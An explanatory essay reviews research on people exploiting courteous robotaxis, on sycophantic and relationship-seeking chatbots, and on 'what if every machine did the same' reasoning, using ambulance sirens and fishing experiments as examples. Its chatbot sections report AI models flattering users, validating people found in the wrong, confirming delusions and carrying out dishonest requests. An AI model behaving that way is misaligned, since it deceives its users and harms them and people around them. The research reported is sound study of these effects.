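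Soni and Fox asked 27 people to make 20 crossings each. They recorded 5,773 moments, and in 572 of these the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to meet. The pedestrian went on to pass first in 57% of those cases. The researchers started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after a pedestrian had passed first, and further away after the vehicle had. This produced more close contests but also pushed the results towards an even split, so 57% is not the rate at which people would pass ahead of a driverless vehicle on the street.

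The researchers then looked for the value of C that made the model's pedestrians yield most like the real ones. The best fit was 3 seconds, meaning that people behaved as if a clash with the vehicle were only as bad as losing 3 seconds. By the single-turn formula, a person with that value of C would accept a one-in-three chance of a clash to save one second, while a person with a C of a million seconds would accept only a one-in-a-million chance.

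People crossing a real road would presumably set C far higher. The vehicle in the experiment moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking speed, and participants had to take small steps to match it. A passenger could stop the vehicle immediately by releasing a switch, and participants knew the passenger would step in if they were in danger. The passenger made three emergency stops, and the participants involved later said they had been deliberately testing the operator. The model also counts a near miss as a clash, so the 3 seconds may partly measure discomfort at the vehicle coming too close.

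The way people yielded is more informative than the 3 seconds. The chance that they had given way rose from almost zero at 4 metres to near certainty close to the vehicle, much as the model predicts. This suggests that people will negotiate with a machine that might not stop, but Soni and Fox did not test a vehicle that always stops, so their results do not show that people would exploit one.

Chang (2025) argues more broadly that laboratory and closed-road studies of pedestrians often oversimplify traffic and remove the risk. The choice of participants matters too. The University of Glasgow's *Self-driving cars may need to adapt to share roads safely with runners* (2026) describes an augmented-reality study in which runners were much more likely than walkers to take risks when crossing. A study of people taking tiny steps therefore cannot show how joggers would behave around the same vehicle.

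### Public roads

Field experiments involve real risk, but researchers have less control over them. For *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (2026), a report for the American road safety regulator, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues drove a Cadillac along Maryland highways in 2019. On some trips it looked like an ordinary car, and on others it carried "self-driving" signs. A researcher in the back seat recorded how passing drivers reacted, while cameras and radar measured how closely other cars followed or cut in.

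Drivers stared at the labelled car for longer than at the ordinary one, looked surprised more often, and sometimes took photographs. They also generally took longer to pass it. But the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two cars in tailgating or cutting in. Drivers were less likely to tailgate when an extra sign read "Automation ON" than when it read "Automation OFF", which suggests that they responded to what the signs meant as well as to their novelty.

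This is some evidence against the idea that drivers will bully any car they believe is automated. However, the signs changed only how the car looked, not how often it gave way, and a highway has no four-way stops where a driver could take the car's turn. A study of courtesy would have to vary how the car behaves, preferably where people have to negotiate. Rothenbucher, Sirkin and colleagues (2016) developed a method that such a study could use. They hid the driver of an ordinary car so that it looked driverless, and observed how pedestrians and cyclists reacted, starting with 67 people.

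Robotaxis now let researchers observe people around cars that really are driverless. The largest body of reports is about Alphabet's Waymo, whose cars were operating in 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Some people take advantage of the cars. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes a driver who posted a video saying that she goes first at intersections even when a Waymo has the right of way. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Phoenix are starting to learn that the cars will give up their turn.

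These stories show that exploitation happens, but not how common it is, since people rarely post videos of uneventful encounters with robotaxis. The cars also do not always give way. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that Fowler, a columnist who tested the cars at crosswalks, recorded more than a dozen in a week that failed to stop for him. Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. A pedestrian who trusted Millard-Ball's prediction completely could therefore be in danger.

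The cars' driving style has also changed. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (June 2025) reported that Waymos had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, as saying the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Bindley later told NPR that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always used to let the other car go first (WUKY, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, 2025).

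Ludwick said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo could not expand in a city as busy as San Francisco without a change. A car can hold up traffic without anyone taking advantage of it, for example by waiting behind a parked delivery truck, so the change does not prove that people exploited the cars' politeness.

The change also makes it harder to compare observations over time. If people in San Francisco treat robotaxis differently in 2026 than they did in 2024, they may have become used to the cars, or they may be responding to more assertive driving. Novelty affects observations even when the software stays the same. Gawking and extra caution will probably fade, and people who meet the cars often may discover, like the players on the bridge, what they can get away with. Both effects would make early observations understate exploitation. Findings from one city may also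 not hold in another where drivers have different habits.

Crash records avoid the bias of news stories, but they capture only collisions. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 cases where the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or light and six where it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. The Waymos' courtesy may have contributed to those six crashes. To test this, researchers would need to know how often human drivers get hit from behind while yielding under similar conditions.

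Computer simulation offers more data, but simulated encounters are weaker evidence than a count of real pedestrian crossings. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) used a model to generate dangerous encounters between pedestrians and vehicles. The simulated pedestrians yielded more often to automated vehicles than to human-driven ones, the opposite of what the bullying prediction suggests. The paper attributes this to greater vigilance towards unfamiliar machines, which would fit the caution Nordhoff and colleagues heard about in interviews.

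### Machines that change how people behave

A machine that acts on someone's behalf can change how that person treats other people. Hirokazu Shirado, Shunichi Kasahara and Nicholas Christakis tested this in 2023 with 150 pairs of people, who drove robotic vehicles remotely in a coordination game. Automatic braking made people more willing to give way to each other. Automatic steering stopped them from developing reciprocity, in which each driver gives way because the other has done so before. This effect continued after the researchers switched the automatic steering off.

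The researchers suggest that braking assistance supported people's choices while steering assistance replaced them. If so, a machine that drives courteously for its users could leave them with less practice at being courteous themselves. A short game cannot show whether this effect would last beyond the session or carry over to ordinary driving, where people rarely meet the same driver again.

Delegation can also make people less honest. In experiments that Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, participants could earn more by misreporting die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16% were when they delegated the reporting to a machine by setting its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. They could ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. In further experiments with written instructions, language models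 were much more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest requests.

The researchers did not always find that people asked machine agents to cheat more often than human ones, so the vague instructions seem to explain at least part of the dishonesty. This is useful to a designer, who can change the controls and see whether users change their requests. The experiments used small sums and simple tasks, so we can't infer from the percentages how many people would cheat on a tax return with an AI's help.

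Machines can also influence people's judgements directly. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 participants sat between two robots and chose which of two words better described a set of images. The robots then gave their own answers, and participants could change theirs. When both robots disagreed with them, participants switched in about a quarter of trials. The researchers had chosen words that fitted the images about equally well, so participants had little reason to keep their first answer. The participants were students and researchers from the building where the experiment took place, so they may be unusually comfortable with robots.

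### Whether exploitation makes courtesy wrong

None of this evidence shows that a machine should stop being courteous. A researcher can record who went first, but needs a rule about who was entitled to go first before calling the behaviour bullying. Cooper and colleagues set that rule for the bridge. At a crosswalk where the law gives pedestrians priority, someone who steps out and relies on a car to stop is using a right, even if this annoys the car's passengers.

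Whether courtesy passes the generalization test depends on the designer's reasons for it. If a car gives way to people in its path to avoid hitting them, that reason still holds when every car does the same and pedestrians take advantage of it, since stopping still prevents collisions. If the car gives way to keep traffic moving, the reason could fail once people start stepping out whenever they like. Evidence that people exploit the car therefore counts against the second reason but not the first, even though cars designed for either reason might behave identically on the road.

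The utility test has to include pedestrians' gains as well as passengers' losses. If one passenger waits five seconds so that one pedestrian doesn't have to, the total waiting time is unchanged. UC Santa Cruz reports that Millard-Ball expected self-driving cars to encourage neighbourhoods built around pedestrians, though cars would be slower. The balance would change if ten cars were queuing behind the first, or if someone used the car's caution to trap its passenger. The latter is plausible, since Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes a passenger left helpless while a Waymo was vandalised.

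Assertive driving also has drawbacks. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo had startled him by accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. The strategy Soni and Fox used poses a credible threat only if there is at least a small risk of something unpleasant. They suggest that the vehicle could come uncomfortably close to people instead of risking a collision, but a designer would still have to justify frightening people to save time.

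A city could also change pedestrians' incentives while the cars keep yielding. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, model cyclists who ride across a crosswalk in front of self-driving cars. Without a fine, riding across while the car stops is worth 20 points to the cyclist, and waiting is worth 3 to 5. They then add a fine of 15 points and find that cyclists wait and cars go, but they also raise the value of waiting to between 15 and 18 points, on the grounds that it is now the correct behaviour. With the fine alone, riding in front of a car that stops would still be worth 5 points, against 3 for waiting, so a cyclist who expected the car to stop would still go first.

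## Measuring how chatbot behaviour affects its users

The utility test depends on how a machine affects people as well as how they react to it. Suppose a woman has cancelled on a friend at the last minute three times and asks a chatbot whether she owes an apology. The chatbot tells her she was right to look after herself, and she clicks thumbs-up. Her click suggests that she liked the answer, but it does not show whether the answer did her any good or how it affected her friend.

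Researchers have three main sources of evidence about how chatbot behaviour affects users. The cheapest to collect is ratings and preference choices, which record whether people liked an answer or which of two they preferred. These concern an answer the person has just read, unlike surveys about which uses of AI are acceptable.

Randomised trials work like vignette experiments, except that researchers vary one trait of a chatbot, such as how much it flatters people, and then measure how the users of each version differ.

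Researchers can also analyse real conversations, using software to classify and summarise them so that nobody has to read private messages. This lets researchers study how people use a chatbot in situations that would be unethical to stage, such as a mental health crisis, but it does not show what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently.

### Approval as a training signal

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or agree with them whether or not they are right. Many researchers suspect that models learn it from human ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested this on three preference datasets. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average than the ones they rejected, but ties were common, and the largest gaps were often where agreement was appropriate. Preferring a validating answer is therefore not always a taste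 for flattery, because people who are right have a good reason to prefer an answer that agrees with them.

User approval misled OpenAI in April 2025. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

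OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each of which scores the model's answers. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simplified version with two signals shows how that can happen:

score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal

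Suppose an answer's overall score is a weighted average of a main signal and users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, with weight w on the thumbs ratings. A frank answer gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher when w is 0.2 (0.74 to 0.66), but raising w to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead (0.72 to 0.68), even though people rate both answers the same as before.

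Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and said that such concerns could block future launches even when the numbers looked good.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed, because the update combined several changes. User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem after the launch. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, rather than to the use of user feedback in general.

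### Flattery and quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common flattery is before studying its effects on people. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had judged that they were. On average, 11 language models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer said visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

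In the main experiment in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 Americans recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite. On seven-point scales, participants who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

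Another 1,605 people read a dilemma with either a flattering or a critical answer. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Participants who believed a human had written the answer trusted it more than those who believed an AI had, but flattery affected both groups' judgement about equally.

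The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral version, so it is unclear whether the flattery made people more stubborn or the criticism made them more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues explain this omission by saying that people often took neutral answers as approval. Nobody established who was at fault in the real quarrels, so the critical chatbot presumably condemned some people who had done nothing wrong, and persuading them to apologise would not be an improvement. The written dilemmas avoid this problem because Reddit users had already judged the person to be in the wrong, but the participants only imagined being that person.

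Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group that used no chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions out of a set of thirty, such as how much money to give a stranger or how to divide an investment. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or with none, and made their choice. The researchers measured the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions:

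gap = average choice of those leaning up − average choice of those leaning down

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in choices between people who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary), even though it gave 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but did not make it significantly wider than with no chat. If flattery pushed people further the way they were already leaning, the gap should have grown. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that AI advice would push people apart.

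The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap and, on tasks with a correct answer, also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The accuracy result matters because a chatbot could also narrow the gap by leading everyone to the same mistake. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn from the facts they are given. The gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly, which fits this explanation.

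Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred flattery. The two findings are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more of it. People may like some validation but dislike a lot of it. The reassuring result also may not apply to quarrels, because someone forecasting the stock market has less pride at stake than someone who has hurt a friend.

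### Companionship over several weeks

A single session cannot show whether people keep liking a chatbot, or what it does to them in the long run. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to one for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly it sought a relationship with the user by adding a "steering vector" to the model's internal activity:

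h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state as it writes, v is a direction in that state associated with relationship-seeking, and λ is the dose. At λ = −1 the model was cold and formal. At λ = +1 it joked, talked about itself as if it had feelings and a past, and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses and either emotional or political topics to discuss.

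The table compares people who had relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) with those who had relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
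| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (not significant) |

Relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, while people's sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month. Both appeal and attachment were greatest at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking, about 0.5. The typical model released in 2025 was at an estimated 0.28.

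The researchers also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. The relationship-seeking models caused only a small part of this. The researchers estimate that these models produced one extra case for every 23 people. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, that implies a rate of about 25%, against about 21% with the relationship-avoiding models. When people also discussed emotional topics, they estimate one extra case for every 11 people.

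To measure attachment by behaviour, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44% did. But the rate did not differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models, so the evidence that warmth increases attachment comes mainly from what participants said.

The confidence interval for the effect on emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so any benefit or harm to the average person within a month was probably small. This does not rule out harm to a few vulnerable people.

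*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a similar result from a four-week trial with 981 people, run by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness, time spent with other people or emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more.

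The same doubt applies to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of AI companions more than once. It reports that sustained companionship predicts less contact with other people, which in turn predicts lower well-being. But among those who kept using their chatbot, the direct link between earlier companionship and later well-being was close to zero and not statistically significant.

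*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier study, found that participants felt less lonely after each daily chatbot session over a week. Loneliness also fell in the control group, so part of the improvement had another cause. But the chatbot users were less lonely than the control group on most days. This result does not contradict the longer trials, because people can feel better just after a conversation without being less lonely a month later.

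Those trials mostly compared one chatbot with another, so they cannot show whether people would have been better off without any. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is better suited to that question because it randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to do something that did not involve AI.

### Patterns in real conversations

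Researchers protect the participants in their trials, so trials rarely capture the worst cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Two of the four authors, including the lead, worked at Anthropic.

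One language model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to disempower the user. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group. In a check, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion that the government was spying on them. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

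The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when users had evidently come to believe something false. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had written and then saying "it wasn't me".

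This fits the idea that people object to harm only when they notice it, but the result follows partly from how the researchers identified harmful actions. They identified many of them by the regret users expressed, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. People who believe something false usually don't know it's false, so their approval is not evidence that the belief is true.

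The higher ratings for potentially disempowering conversations are harder to interpret. This category includes conversations in which users repeatedly asked for help with personal decisions, and they may have been pleased because the help was good. Sharma and colleagues also note that users rated whole conversations, and that nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

A further test suggests that training on preferences does not necessarily make disempowering answers more common. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and used a model of human preferences to pick the highest-rated ones. Selecting answers this way made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common. The preference model had also learned to favour honest and harmless answers, so it did not reflect users' clicks alone, but it still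 did not reliably steer Claude away from disempowering answers.

### When people like what does not help them

A developer who uses ratings to choose how a chatbot behaves is in effect following the action plan "if users prefer agreement, agree with them". Ratings are evidence only about the user's satisfaction at the time, which is one part of the total utility that the utility test covers.

Timing may be one reason why what users like conflicts with what benefits them. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve users' well-being, lists effects that may appear only days or weeks later, such as less regret, progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Kirk and colleagues show that even liking depends on when researchers measure it. A developer who compared the chatbots in their study after the first session would have overestimated the lasting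 appeal of the warmer ones. Asking users to rate the same chatbot again after a month would correct this error, but not users' mistakes about what is good for them.

Ratings also don't measure effects on anyone except the user. In the example of the cancelled plans, the friend loses an apology and perhaps a friendship. The utility test counts these losses even if the woman never regrets anything. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which suggests how such losses happen.

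A product can also create the preferences that seem to justify it. After four weeks with a relationship-seeking model, people were keener to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single session had no significant effect a month later. A company that cited this demand as evidence that its companion was good for people would be using an effect of the product to justify the product. People's tastes often change for good reasons, as when someone learns to enjoy a difficult kind of music, but this change is suspicious because demand rose while enjoyment fell and health did not improve.

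### The charge of paternalism

Critics can reply that researchers have no right to tell adults what is good for them. The woman who cancelled on her friend may be exhausted and know that she needs comfort more than criticism that evening. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to apologise as a good sign, but someone with an abusive partner may need to apologise less. People can also value an enjoyable conversation even if it doesn't improve their score on a health questionnaire. And if regular users already discount flattery, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, they may not need developers to protect them from it.

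Sharma and colleagues share some of this concern. They say that relying on someone else's judgement is not in itself disempowering, but that a chatbot which replaces the user's values with its own may disempower the user even if it is meant to help. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users, and promises them more control. Letting people choose a chatbot's manner is less heavy-handed than deciding for them, but it works best when they know how the choice may affect them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer manner made people more likely to believe that AI is conscious, an effect few would expect from a tone setting.

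Some ethical theories don't treat preferences as decisive, but much of the dispute is about facts. The critics assume that ratings reflect what users would want if they understood the effects. Researchers could test this by telling people, before they choose a chatbot, that those who talked to a flattering one were less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues suggested in their preprint that people might like flattery less once they notice it. If most people still chose the flattering chatbot, there would be little case for overriding them for their own good, but if most switched, the original ratings would have reflected a lack of information.

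Another approach is to ask people at the start what they want from the chatbot, such as feeling less lonely or getting on better with a sister, and check a month later whether they got it. This would measure the chatbot against the users' own standards. Researchers could also ask about regret, though people sometimes regret good advice that turned out badly. A lack of regret means little if the chatbot has misled someone about the facts. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most users who had adopted false beliefs kept them, so in such cases researchers need to check for themselves whether the beliefs are true.

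Researchers could test whether a product has shaped its users' preferences by randomly assigning people to warm or cool chatbots for a month, giving everyone a few weeks without either, and then letting them choose. If the people who had used the warm one still preferred it and could say what it had done for them, their preference would deserve more weight than a craving that disappeared during the break.

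This evidence would not settle what the user owes to other people. The woman may prefer the flattering answer while fully understanding its effects, and still be wrong not to apologise. To learn how the answer affected both of them, researchers would also have to ask the friend, which Cheng and colleagues did not do.

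## Estimating what would happen if every machine did the same

In the trials of flattering chatbots, the researchers changed only the participants' chatbots. If every chatbot took its user's side, the friend in the example of the cancelled plans would probably have one too, and it would tell her she was right to be angry. The quarrel might then go worse than the trials suggest. The generalization test almost always raises this difficulty, because usually nobody has observed a world in which every machine does the same.

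### Why a small trial is not enough

Let m be the share of machines that follow a rule, and f(m) the average outcome over all of them:

f(m) = m × a(m) + (1 − m) × b(m)

Here a(m) is the average outcome for machines that follow the rule and b(m) the average for those that don't. In a small trial, researchers switch a few machines to the rule and compare them with the rest, which gives a(m) − b(m) at today's value of m. The designer needs f(1) − f(0), which equals a(1) − b(0). The two differences are equal if a and b stay the same as m grows. They can differ widely under interference, where one person's outcome depends on which treatment other people receive.

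The numbers in this siren example are invented. A siren saves 3 minutes if every driver yields, and proportionally less if fewer do. When ambulances use sirens only for emergencies, 90% of drivers yield, so a siren saves 2.7 minutes. If all ambulances used sirens on every trip, only 20% would yield, and a siren would save 0.6 minutes. In this example, 20 of every 100 trips are emergencies, and the share of drivers who yield falls linearly as more ambulances adopt the every-trip rule.

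| Ambulances following the rule | Drivers who yield | Minutes saved per siren trip | Minutes saved per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.7 | 54 |
| Half | 55% | 1.65 | 99 |
| All | 20% | 0.6 | 60 |

A trial with a single ambulance would overstate the benefit. Drivers would not notice one extra siren, so the ambulance would save 2.7 minutes on each of its 100 trips, or 270 minutes in total instead of 54. The gain in the trial would be 216 minutes, but it would be 6 minutes if every ambulance did the same.

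Even that gain of 6 is misleading. Each emergency patient loses 2.1 minutes, and the total rises only because the 80 routine patients each gain 0.6. A minute matters far more to someone whose heart has stopped than to someone going home after a check-up, so the designer has to decide how to weigh the minutes before comparing f(1) with f(0).

Read literally, the generalization test does not detect the problem. The reason for using the siren was that it can get the ambulance there sooner. The ambulance still arrives 0.6 minutes sooner, so the plan passes even though more than three quarters of the benefit is lost. One remedy is to state the reason more fully. If the designer's real reason is that the siren saves enough time to justify the danger of driving with it, the plan may well fail at 0.6 minutes. The threshold then depends partly on how dangerous it is to drive with a siren, which researchers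 have measured.

### What researchers know about real sirens

*Joint Statement on Lights & Siren Vehicle Operations* (Kupas, Zavadsky and colleagues, 2022) summarises the American evidence on behalf of ambulance, fire and medical organisations. More than a dozen studies found that lights and sirens save between 42 seconds and 3.8 minutes on average. Using them raises the chance of a crash by 50% on the way to a patient and almost triples it on the way to hospital. Crews use them on 74% of trips to patients and 21.6% of trips to hospital, but only 6.9% of siren responses to medical calls lead to a potentially lifesaving intervention.

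These figures suggest that the hypothetical world is closer to current practice than it sounds. If the two kinds of trip are equally common, American ambulances already use sirens on about 48% of them, so constant use would roughly double the number of siren trips. Most sirens today are also for patients who turn out not to need lifesaving treatment, yet enough drivers must still be yielding, because sirens save time. A fall to 20% therefore looks pessimistic, at least if drivers react only to how often they hear sirens. They might react more strongly to a news report that most sirens are for routine trips.

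For *Effectiveness of media awareness campaigns*, Shaikh, Baig and Polkowski (2017) had observers in Karachi watch 521 vehicles that were in front of an ambulance and had room to move. The share that gave way was 60.8% before a media campaign, 79.7% during it and 77% afterwards. Without a comparison city, the researchers cannot be sure that the campaign caused the whole rise, but the share of drivers who yield clearly isn't fixed. Earlier research in Karachi had attributed ambulance delays partly to drivers' negligence and partly to ambulance crews who misused their sirens. The 2017 study did not measure whether the misuse had caused the negligence.

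Two Swedish simulator experiments come closer to that question. They used in-car alerts that warn drivers of an approaching emergency vehicle, some of which were false. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* (Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz, 2023), by the third emergency vehicle, drivers who had received only true alerts moved over in 14.2 seconds, compared with 18.3 seconds for drivers who had received at least one false alert. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026), drivers whose first alert was false delayed the next emergency vehicle by 8.45 seconds, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true. After each group had received one true and one false alert, the order no longer made a difference.

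So a single false alarm can slow drivers down, and a true one seems to restore some of their trust. But the drivers in the simulator could tell that an alert was false, because no vehicle came. On the road, an ambulance with a routine patient looks the same as one with a dying patient, so drivers could not learn from individual trips that sirens no longer reliably signaled an emergency.

Hospital staff may also rely on sirens. *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke* (Wham, Nicke and colleagues, 2026) covered 3,161 patients and found that trips with sirens were 2.7 minutes shorter. Patients who arrived with sirens also had a brain scan after about 10 minutes, compared with 20 for the others, and their scans were still faster after adjusting for stroke severity and whether the crew had warned the hospital. The researchers suggest that a siren may make staff treat a patient as more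 urgent. If so, constant siren use would remove this signal as well. The loss might be small, because patients who arrived with sirens did not get clot treatment significantly sooner or leave hospital in better health. Crews chose when to use the siren, so unmeasured differences between patients may also explain part of the faster scans.

### How people answer "what if everyone did that?"

Ordinary people sometimes reason in a similar way. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied universalization, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. The words "felt free" matter. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but there is nothing wrong with being one. If everyone felt free to become a dentist, most people still wouldn't want to. The model therefore counts only the "interested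 parties", those who would do the act if they felt morally free to:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × [U(0) − U(nᵢ)] + β))

Here nᵢ is the number of interested parties and U(n) is the total welfare when n people act. The number τ sets how strongly a loss of welfare affects the judgement, and β sets which way people lean when the two worlds are about equally good. With τ = 1 and β = 0, someone who sees no difference between the worlds has a 50% chance of calling the act acceptable. If welfare is 2 units lower in the world where all interested parties act, the chance falls to 12%.

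In the earlier notation, people compare f(0) with f at the share who would want to act, which may be well below 1. The generalization test is similarly limited to those who have the reasons in the action plan, so a designer needs to know how many others have them. If only a third of ambulance services wanted to use sirens on routine trips, the relevant figure would be f(1/3).

Levine and colleagues tested the model with a story about John, one of 20 people fishing on a lake. A new hook catches more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. 76% of participants found it acceptable for him to use it when the others had no interest in it, but only 44% did when the others would have liked to use it but had decided not to. John's act is harmless in both versions, so a person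 who considered only its actual consequences would judge it the same way in each.

A further experiment tested whether participants were simply copying the restraint of the other fishers. In this experiment, all the others avoided the hook out of a personal commitment to traditional fishing. John's act was acceptable to 51% of participants when the hook could destroy the fish population if too many people used it, and to 93% when it could not. The others showed the same restraint in both versions, so the difference must come from what would happen if everyone used the hook. The researchers excluded about 40% of participants in each experiment for failing questions about the story, so these results describe attentive readers.

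The third study matters most for Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's scheme. John now runs a tour boat and can raise his profits with a new motor oil. If everyone used the oil, the fish would die and the fishers would suffer, but John would still make his extra money. In a separate group of participants, 90% agreed that John would be no less likely to achieve his goal. Yet the share who found his act acceptable fell from 71% when the fishers had no interest in the oil to 42% when they did. People were weighing everyone's welfare, whereas the generalization test depends on whether the agent's own reasons would still hold.

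John's plan would pass all three of Kim and colleagues' tests. His reasons would still hold if everyone did the same, and because nobody else uses the oil, his act harms nobody and disrupts nobody's plans. Someone who shares the majority's view will think the tests miss something, as Kim and colleagues allow. A survey that asks whether it would be all right if every ambulance did this would mostly collect judgements about welfare, so researchers would also need to ask whether drivers would still yield.

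Not everyone universalizes. When the same people judged several versions of the fishing story, 55% always accepted John's act and 18% always rejected it. Only 27% changed their answer depending on the number of interested parties.

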